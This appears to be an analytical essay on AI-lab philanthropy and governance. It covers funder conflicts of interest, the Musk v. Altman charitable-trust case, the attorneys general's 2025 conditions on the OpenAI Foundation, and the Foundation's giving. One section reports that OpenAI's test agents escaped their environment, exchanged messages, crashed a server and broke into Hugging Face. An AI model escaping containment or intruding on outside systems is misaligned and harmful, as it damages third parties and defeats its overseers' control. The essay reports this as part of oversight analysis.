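These critics have described incentives but have not identified an evaluation that someone softened to please a donor. Such a case would be hard to find, since the public rarely sees a report's earlier drafts or learns which studies went unfunded. People can reasonably worry about the incentives without assuming that current evaluations are dishonest.

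Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also argued that Redwood's work would not exist without charitable money. He said that governments are slow to act and have had trouble keeping staff at their AI safety institutes, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. This is a strong argument for charitable funding, but the money need not come from people with shares in the labs.

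### Recusal, separate funds and other safeguards

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict takes no part in the decision, works well when only one member of a team has a tie to an applicant. It would have been hard to use in 2017, because Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy and was going to take the board seat himself. If he had recused himself, his colleagues would still have been judging a plan centered on their boss. Recusal is also less useful if most of the team has friends at the labs.

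Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy resigned from Anthropic's board because the position conflicted with his employer's policy work. One critic found this worrying, since a company that wanted strong regulation should have had no trouble with a director who argued for it. But a director has duties to the company, and resigning was the simplest way for Muehlhauser to avoid having to choose between those duties and his work.

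Separate funds are another option. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it set up funds for particular causes that outside donors can join, so an Anthropic employee can pay for malaria prevention without being involved in AI grants. But dividing money by cause doesn't solve the problem with evaluators, which is the source of their funding. Coefficient Giving could set up a fund for groups that assess labs, and that fund could refuse lab shares and any proceeds from them.

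Evaluators can also refuse money, but their rules vary. Transformer reported that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, while MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. Transformer has a conflict too, because its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which Transformer has disclosed, although its publisher, the Tarbell Center, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. A ban on direct gifts may miss money that arrives through a donor-advised fund or a large grantmaker, so a recipient would need to ask where its donors got the money.

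Coefficient Giving has called for more funders of AI safety, acknowledging that it provides a large share of the money and may have blind spots. New donors would help only if they chose their own grants. If Anthropic's employees leave that choice to Coefficient Giving, they will add money without adding independent judgement.

Nonprofits that hold lab shares could sell them and buy a broad mix of investments, so that their budgets no longer depended on one company. Funders could also pay evaluators several years in advance, which would make it harder to punish an unwelcome report. Both steps would weaken the financial link, though they wouldn't change anyone's friendships or opinions. Donors who have never owned lab shares could also fund evaluators. Ten grants as large as Redwood's would total $360 million, less than 1% of the expected $40 billion a year that Berger described.

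## Can a donor enforce the purpose of a gift in court?

In California a donor can sue over the use of a gift, but has to prove what the gift was for and sue in time. *Musk v. Altman* is the main test of these rules for gifts to an AI lab. Musk filed the case in federal court on 5 August 2024, claiming that he had given to a nonprofit that would share its technology and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed, profit-making business. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had the right to sue. Four months later a jury found that he had waited too long, so no court has decided whether OpenAI misused his gifts.

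### When a gift creates a trust

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use certain property for a stated charitable purpose, and the person who creates one is called its settlor. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge listed three elements:

- The settlor showed an intention to create a trust.
- There was property for the trust to cover.
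- The purpose was charitable.

A donor who wants to create a charitable trust has to make that intention known to others, so a condition kept private has no effect. Musk's money was obviously property, and advancing knowledge is a charitable purpose, so the argument was mostly about what he had intended and what he had told OpenAI.

The legal question depended on a distinction in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. A gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as a gift to a hospital for medical research, creates a trust, but an outright gift or a gift for the charity's general purposes does not. Musk said that his two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, gave his gifts a specific purpose, and OpenAI disagreed.

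Both conditions described what OpenAI already was, so it was unclear whether they added anything to an ordinary gift. The judge thought they could, reasoning that a gift to support medical research at a research hospital creates a trust even though the hospital already does such research.

The comparison with a hospital is imperfect. A hospital also treats patients, so a gift restricted to research rules out a lot of other spending from the start. Musk's conditions ruled out very little in 2016, because OpenAI was already a nonprofit that published its work, and they would have mattered only once OpenAI wanted to change.

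The purpose of an unrestricted grant to a lab with a broad mission is hard to enforce. OpenAI's incorporation papers give its purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", which covers almost anything an AI lab might do. Under them, OpenAI will seek to open source its technology "when applicable", but they don't specify who decides when that is. A donor who gives simply to support OpenAI's mission can't expect a court to read stricter terms into the gift.

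Open Philanthropy described its $30 million grant to OpenAI as "general support", so under the Restatement's rule the grant probably created no trust. Open Philanthropy would have had little basis for suing even if OpenAI had spent all the money on making its systems more capable. OpenAI's directors still had to follow the charity's own stated purposes, but enforcing those is mainly the attorney general's job.

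A donor can also make a conditional gift, which the recipient loses if it breaks the condition. When a gift is ambiguous, California courts prefer to treat it as a trust, according to the same judge's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). They treat it as conditional only if the document expressly says that the recipient will forfeit the gift or that somebody can reclaim it, and Musk had no such document.

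### Why the judge let Musk sue

A person who brings a claim needs standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim before a court. In its October 2025 motion to end Musk's case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the state's supreme court allowed trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" to sue as well. The court wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, but it was less worried about lawsuits from the few people responsible for the charity. It also remarked, though not as part of its decision, that donors who had directed their gifts to certain purposes had an interest in the trust.

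A California appeals court went further in 2005 and let a donor enforce the terms of its gift. A foundation had given the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) money for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic science research. According to the judge's account, UCLA failed to hire anyone qualified for the post. When the foundation sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could do so, but the court disagreed.

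The Restatement also changed between 1959, when it said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, and 2012, when a new version allowed it. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. The judge found that California courts regularly relied on the newer version, and concluded that Musk could sue as the settlor of the alleged trust. She also found that he had a special interest in the trust, because he had kept a right to advise on the money and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

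OpenAI's other argument was that Musk's interest in the money ended when he gave it through intermediaries. For this it relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert had sued the charity that managed his donor-advised fund because he thought its fees were too high, and he lost.

The judge saw three differences between the cases. Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, while Pinkert had sued the fund's manager. Musk relied on his right to advise the fund to give to OpenAI, which he had kept and used, but Pinkert had never had a right to advise on where the fees went. Musk also claimed to have restricted his gift, which Pinkert had not done. The judge added that a ruling for OpenAI would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

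The judge's conclusion is sensible for donors, but it does not bind other courts, and a higher court could question it. Musk's contributions to the funds had to be unconditional, so it is not obvious how his conditions still applied when the funds granted the money. The judge relied on the fact that he had recommended the grants and the sponsors had made them.

The right she recognised is also narrow. In March 2025 she had dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI's directors were making deals in their own financial interest. California allows only the attorney general, people the attorney general authorises, and the charity's directors, officers and members to bring such claims. Musk was none of these, and in April the attorney general declined to join his lawsuit. A donor may therefore be able to sue to enforce the terms of a gift but not to challenge how the charity is run.

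Whether a donor can sue also depends on which state's law applies. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, argued that a California statute on standing did not apply to it. The judge applied California law because OpenAI had its main office, its charitable assets and most of its activities there. Donors in other states may find it harder to sue. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* points out that donors don't always have standing to enforce their wishes. The Roundtable, an association for donors, has introduced a model bill in several states to let donors sue.

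### The evidence about Musk's conditions

In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers decided only that a reasonable person could believe Musk, not that he had created a trust. A judge can end a case without a trial only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about facts that matter, and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion. Ten months earlier, she had refused Musk's request to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit, calling the existence of a trust "a toss-up".

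The UCLA gift shows what was missing:

| | UCLA professorship | Musk's gifts to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | A gift agreement | Emails and text messages |
| Stated use | A chair in cardiothoracic surgery, to support basic science research | Disputed |
| What would break the terms | UCLA does not meet the conditions for the chair | Disputed |
| What happens then | The gift moves to the University of California, San Francisco, or another of the state's medical schools | Nothing agreed |

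Musk's best evidence from before he gave any money was his 2015 exchange with Altman about governance. Altman asked for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that he did not want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman told Musk he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The exchange shows that Musk cared about OpenAI's purpose and that Altman knew it, but neither man wrote that OpenAI would have to return the money, or do anything else, if the plan changed.

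The evidence from late 2017 is stronger, but it concerns a slightly different question. After Musk's ultimatum that September, the others assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and called converting it without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt". Read alone, these remarks are reasons not to convert, but days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking about switching to a for-profit.

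At least one outsider also understood the donors' purpose as Musk did. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about a planned commercial venture, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

The notes and Scott's email help show that OpenAI misled Musk, but they don't show that he attached conditions to his gifts in 2016. By November 2017 he had already given most of his money, so those gifts cannot have depended on assurances he had not yet received. The judge thought this timing affected how much he might recover, or when he should have sued, but that it did not defeat his fraud claim. The jury never considered fraud, because the only claims against OpenAI before it were breach of charitable trust and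 unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense.

OpenAI's strongest reply was that Musk had negotiated for control of a for-profit OpenAI and proposed attaching it to Tesla, which makes it hard to believe that nonprofit status was a fundamental condition of his gifts. Musk's side could point out that he had insisted during those talks on keeping OpenAI a "philanthropic endeavor", but he never clearly explained how that would work with Tesla's shareholders involved.

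Musk weakened his case again in February 2025, when he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI told the court that the offer contradicted his claim that nobody should be allowed to transfer the assets. The judge agreed that it undermined his argument that a transfer would do irreparable harm. During the trial, with the jury out of the room, she called the whole case "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit competitor.

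In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", Bloomberg reported. That was too strong for the case as a whole, given Brockman's notes, but it was close to the truth on whether Musk had set conditions when he first gave the money.

The parties also disputed whether any trust property was left. OpenAI and Microsoft said OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. If a donor pays for a year's rent and the charity uses the office for its research that year, the charity has arguably done what the donor wanted. Musk's side answered that the donations had helped create technology that OpenAI later moved into its commercial arm. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, more than 3,500 times what Musk gave. A rule that let donors trace spent money into everything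 it helped build would give them a powerful remedy, but it would be very hard to apply fairly when hundreds of employees, other donors and investors had also contributed.

Musk also changed his position on who should get the money. In January 2026 he asked for OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). In April he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity instead, and for Altman to be removed from its board. The new request fit a charitable trust claim much better, because such a trust is supposed to benefit the public. OpenAI complained that he was changing his case just before the trial.

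### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. The judge had split it into two phases, with a jury hearing the evidence on liability and the judge alone deciding on remedies (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, so the judge did not have to accept its verdict.

The nine jurors started deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that Wazzan had been testifying about damages for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had finished. According to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), the jurors needed to answer only two of the eight questions on their form. Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped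 OpenAI breach the trust failed along with the main claim.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

### How the time limit worked

A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years of the date the plaintiff discovered the breach, or had enough information that he should have discovered it. That date can be later than the breach itself. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew or should have known about the breach before 5 August 2021.

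The American Bazaar reported that each claim had its own cut-off date. Unjust enrichment had a two-year limit. The cut-off for Microsoft was later than for OpenAI because Musk did not add Microsoft to the case until November 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk stops his quarterly gifts and, by his own testimony, begins to suspect that the others are swindling him |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the commercial arm |
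| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the commercial arm |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for breach of charitable trust |
| 14 November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
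| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he could not have known the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion deal. OpenAI argued that he should have known by 2019 at the latest. The limitations period ended in March 2022 if it began when OpenAI announced its commercial arm, or in September 2023 if it began with Musk's public complaint about Microsoft. He sued 11 months after the later date.

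Musk had a reasonable point about how little OpenAI had told him. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman gave him the details of the cap on profits or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. This is partly why the judge twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late and left that question to the jury.

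But the limitations period can start before a plaintiff knows everything. Musk had received the terms of the new company in 2018, and in 2020 he publicly accused OpenAI of being the opposite of open. The jury's answer seems right on this evidence.

The time limit is a particular problem for donors to a lab that changes slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that a nonprofit still controlled everything and that the cap on profits protected its mission. By the time the change was beyond doubt, it was too late to sue. These donors have to act on early signs, when they may still be on good terms with the lab and the court may think they have nothing to complain about.

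### The appeal

Musk promised an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on the day of the verdict, and his lawyers were preparing one by 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). There was no public sign of a ruling by early December. The appeal could be delayed because part of the case is unfinished in the trial court. SFist (2026) reported that the judge still had to deal with Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when raising money, and federal appeals often have to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim.

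Musk will probably find it hard to win on appeal. Fortune reported that the judge suggested as much after the verdict, because when he should have known of the alleged breach was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, said that such findings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance" (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). Musk would have a better chance if he argued that the judge misstated the legal test for when the time limit starts. Even if he won, he would usually get only another chance to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI breached it.

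### What the verdict did and did not decide

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said it would set a precedent for looting charities. Calling it a technicality is fair, but he exaggerated the precedent, since the jury did not endorse what OpenAI had done. The January order is more useful to future donors, and it was mostly in their favour.

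OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also claimed too much. He told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". He also said that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That may be true, but the jurors had to decide only whether Musk had sued too late, not why. They also did not reach OpenAI's argument that he had forfeited his right to a remedy by trying to hire away its staff.

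Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos. OpenAI's side answered that its nonprofit owned a stake worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. These arguments depend on different ideas of what a donor is owed. OpenAI has succeeded if the purpose was to have a rich charity, but the size of the stake is irrelevant if the purpose was to have a nonprofit that did the research itself and shared the results. If the purpose had been written down, the court would have known which idea to use.

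The Philanthropy Roundtable thinks the verdict left the question of donor intent unresolved. The group had also hoped to learn whether founders could use an implied contract among themselves to control how a charity later uses their money. The trial was unlikely to answer this, because Musk had replaced his claim for breach of an implied contract with one for unjust enrichment in October 2025.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by academics at the University of Western Australia, argues more broadly that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to make nonprofits follow their rules. Musk's case is good evidence for this. He had almost unlimited money for lawyers and years of emails with the people he was suing, and he still did not get an answer. Most donors would have given up much earlier, and few would have had as strong a commercial reason to continue.

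### Clauses a donor could write into a gift

A donor who wants an enforceable purpose should get the lab to sign the terms before transferring any money. The wording in the table is an example that a lawyer would need to adapt to the state and the gift.

| Clause | Possible wording | What it would have changed for Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The lab will use this gift only for research on controlling advanced AI, and will publish the results within 12 months." | The court could have read his purpose in one document |
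| Ownership | "A tax-exempt charity will keep control of all technology that this gift helps to pay for." | OpenAI would have needed his consent to move the technology, or would have been clearly in breach |
| Reports | "Every March the lab will report its spending under this gift and let the donor inspect the accounts." | He would not have depended on informal updates |
| Notice | "The lab will write to the donor 90 days before moving technology or staff to a company." | Both sides would have known when the time limit started |
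| Transfer of funds | "If the lab breaks these terms, it will pay the amount of this gift to the following charity." | There would have been an agreed remedy |
| Right to sue | "The donor, or the following charity, may enforce these terms in court as a contract and as a charitable trust." | OpenAI would have found it harder to dispute his standing |

The purpose clause matters most because it separates the gift from general support. It has to exclude something the lab might want to do. "To advance safe AI" excludes almost nothing, since a lab could say that nearly all its research qualifies. A promise to be "open source" also needs a definition, because a lab might publish its papers but not its models, or delay releasing its models for two years.

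A donor can copy the reporting rules that already apply when a private foundation gives to a company, including yearly accounts and access to the books. The notice clause is less common but would have been especially useful at OpenAI. With it, the donor would learn of a change while there was still time to object, and there would be little room to argue later about what the donor knew.

If the lab breaks the terms, the money should normally go to another charity, as in the UCLA agreement. A donor who takes a tax deduction usually can't keep a right to get the money back. Donors who use a donor-advised fund should make sure the terms appear in the agreement between the fund's sponsor and the lab.

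Courts decide who has standing, so no clause can guarantee the donor a hearing. But under the Restatement, a settlor who expressly keeps a power to advise on the use of the gift has a special interest in enforcing it. Naming another charity as a second enforcer would help if the donor died, lost interest or started a rival company, as Musk did. The Philanthropy Roundtable warns that courts do not always treat gift agreements as binding contracts, so the agreement should say that both sides intend it to be binding.

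A clause that only returns the original gift may be too weak to change what a successful lab does. Musk's $38 million was less than 4% of Microsoft's first investment, and OpenAI could easily have paid that much to another charity in 2019 and continued with its plans. A clause about ownership of the technology would have been a much greater obstacle. But it would also have made OpenAI less attractive to investors when gifts were running out, so its founders might well have refused the money on those terms.

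## Who holds OpenAI's charity to account now?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main officials who can hold OpenAI's charity to its purpose. In October 2025 they let OpenAI reorganise after it accepted about 20 conditions. No donor is a party to those conditions, and a donor who thinks the charity as a whole has strayed from its purpose can usually only complain to an attorney general.

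### Why attorneys general do this work

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors or sell their shares, and the people it is supposed to help are often too numerous or too scattered to go to court. OpenAI is an extreme case because its mission is to benefit everyone. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects charities' assets, and this covers charities from other states that operate in California. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it answers to both attorneys general.

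An attorney general has much less power over an ordinary business than over a charity. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded in November 2025, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, explained that the attorneys general had power over OpenAI's business through the charity as long as the charity managed it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the charity a minority shareholder that would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Whitmer said this would have removed most of the power that the attorneys general had over the company.

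Critics petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to his office that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of the critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. But under pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control.

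Both attorneys general are elected and have their own interests too, and California gains a lot from having OpenAI in the state. The agreement Bonta's office signed begins with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's commitment to California, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. A donor who cared only about the mission would not have asked for that condition, though this doesn't mean that Bonta was lenient with the company.

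### The conditions of October 2025

Jennings started her review in October 2024 and hired the advisers Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI and California signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The next day Delaware announced a statement of no objection with largely the same conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company through special shares called Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the board's written approval for certain changes, including any change to its mission or a sale of its main assets. Two-thirds of investors can also remove a director, according to 80,000 Hours, but they can't choose the replacement. The Foundation has this control only while it holds the Class N stock,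 and its own board decides whether to give up the stock.

The most important condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. On everything else, such as prices or how widely to share the benefits of AI, they still balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

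Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version of this condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone on both boards had to leave the company's. Delaware's version requires just two directors in total who serve only on the Foundation's board, including the chair of the safety committee.

The Foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to any of four changes:

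- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the rights of the Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

He can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count until it contains all the important facts. But he has no express veto, so if he objected, he would have to negotiate or go to court. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

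The agreement is a contract that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. Bonta also reserved all his rights and relied on OpenAI's information being accurate, so he could presumably reopen the matter if it was not. These terms give him more grounds to act than the mission alone would. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that, as of 2025, no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission.

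### What outsiders can check

In September 2026, Whitmer and four colleagues assessed each of the 20 conditions in an update from their campaign, Not For Private Gain (2026). They found OpenAI clearly compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. The table covers the main conditions and includes events up to early December.

| Condition | What the public can see | Position |
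|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | The company's charter and announcements | In force |
| Second director on the Foundation's board only | Lists of both boards | Met in September 2026 |
| Yearly public report on progress towards the mission | The report itself | No sign of the first one |
| Only the mission counts on safety | The rule, but not the directors' reasoning | Disputed |
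| Safety committee can halt releases | Testimony at the Musk trial, but not the contract | Two formal delays |
| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources for free | Very little, because the contract is secret | No known staff for oversight in September 2026 |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Directors' outside interests, but not how the board judged them | Disputed |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | Nothing, unless somebody announces it | No known event that required notice |
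| Regular meetings with Bonta's office | Nothing | Unknown |

Outsiders can easily check who sits on a board or whether a document exists, but they can learn much less about how directors make decisions, although those decisions matter more. The best public evidence about the safety committee came from Musk's lawsuit, when Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more information, and he said nobody had pushed back. Without the trial, the public might not have known that the committee had ever used its powers.

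The yearly report was supposed to fill some of these gaps. The agreement calls for one "at least annually" but sets no date for the first. Not For Private Gain expected it about a year after the reorganisation, which would have been late October 2026. It asked OpenAI to explain in the report which decisions count as "safety and security", since the committee's approval right depends on the answer. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep control after a sale of shares to the public.

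### The Hugging Face break-in

A serious incident tested the safety conditions within nine months. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages in May but had not understood what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

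The safety committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it included these decisions. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, though it did say the committee would oversee the investigation.

Whitmer and his colleagues rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission when making decisions about safety. That seems fair, but the evidence is indirect. The duty binds directors, but employees seem to have made most of the decisions, and a careless decision doesn't show that anybody put profit first. The break-in is stronger evidence that a committee of part-time directors can't follow what happens inside the company without its own staff.

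Bonta responded with his general powers. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and called the company a public nuisance. An attorney general could make claims like these against any company, whether or not a charity controlled it.

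The day after Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a plan to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. The plan includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. The public could learn more from it than from the 2025 agreement about how OpenAI works in practice. But OpenAI designed the pilot and accepted the assessors, and the plan is separate from the conditions that Bonta can enforce.

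### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth roughly $130 billion after the reorganisation. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, a total of $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

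The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of this was probably a single round of $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called that round a small fraction of the Foundation's wealth.

The comparison critics usually make is with private foundations, which must pay out about 5% of their assets a year:

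- $41 million ÷ $167 billion = about 0.025%
- 5% of $167 billion = about $8.4 billion

On these figures, the Foundation gave about 0.5% of the $8.4 billion the rule would require. That sum is close to what the Gates Foundation spends in a year.

The 5% payout rule does not apply because the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is legally a public charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is on the form for charities other than private foundations. Some commentators thought the reorganisation had changed the foundation's status, but Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from a UCLA centre on nonprofit law, explains why it is still a public charity. Aprill also has concerns about some of the rules for both kinds of charity. It seems odd that a family foundation with $10 million must pay out 5% a year while a charity with $167 billion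 has no minimum.

The ratio is also a poor measure by itself. The Foundation started 2025 with $14 million, gave away almost three times that amount, and received its new shares only on 28 October. Even so, at a yearly rate of 5%, it would have given about $1.5 billion in the remaining 65 days, 36 times what it gave.

The $167 billion is also an estimate, because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded. In March 2026 investors put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's stake was then worth about $190 billion if all the money bought new shares, which would have reduced its holding to 22.3%. The Foundation's grants therefore fell relative to the value of its stake that month, although the grants themselves did not change. If the share price halved, the ratio of grants to stake would double.

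Unlisted shares are harder to spend than cash, but that only partly excuses the Foundation. To raise $8.4 billion, it would have had to sell about 6% of its shares, and investors were clearly willing to buy far more OpenAI shares than that. The Foundation should not lose control by selling ordinary shares either, since its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock.

A better test is whether the Foundation is giving at the pace its own plans require. It made an initial commitment of $25 billion, and in March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news brief on the tax filing, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That is about 24 times its giving in 2025, and the Foundation appears to be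 on schedule. At $1 billion a year, though, giving away the $25 billion would take 25 years.

Not For Private Gain argues that this is too slow, given that OpenAI's chief executive expected to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. If the next few years matter most, money that arrives in 2040 may be of little use. But the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive of its own in September. A new team that had to give away $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it. Slow hiring is the more reasonable complaint, since the Foundation could have begun recruiting as soon as the reorganisation was settled.

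Some of the Foundation's spending may also benefit OpenAI's business. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to be contributing company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution mainly saved the company an expense.

### The Report Card's verdicts

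The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, judged OpenAI on the first year of the agreement. It is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, because it mentions its authors' own letter to Bonta of May 2026 and the coalition has written to him several times. EyesOnOpenAI has more than 60 member organisations, including labour and civil-rights groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a member of the coalition urged Bonta to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI".

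On governance, the *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026. The *Report Card* describes Christiano's appointment as a last-minute move during an uproar over safety.

The criticism of the timing is weak, because Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline and OpenAI chose an alignment researcher who had publicly doubted that the industry was on track. The criticism of the numbers is stronger, since two directors can ask questions and object, but the other nine can outvote them. Christiano and Kolter may have more influence on the safety committee. It had four members in November 2025, so they would be two of five if the others have stayed.

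Serving on both boards does not necessarily give a director a personal reason to favour the company, but Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties affect a director's independence, and it has not published its standard.

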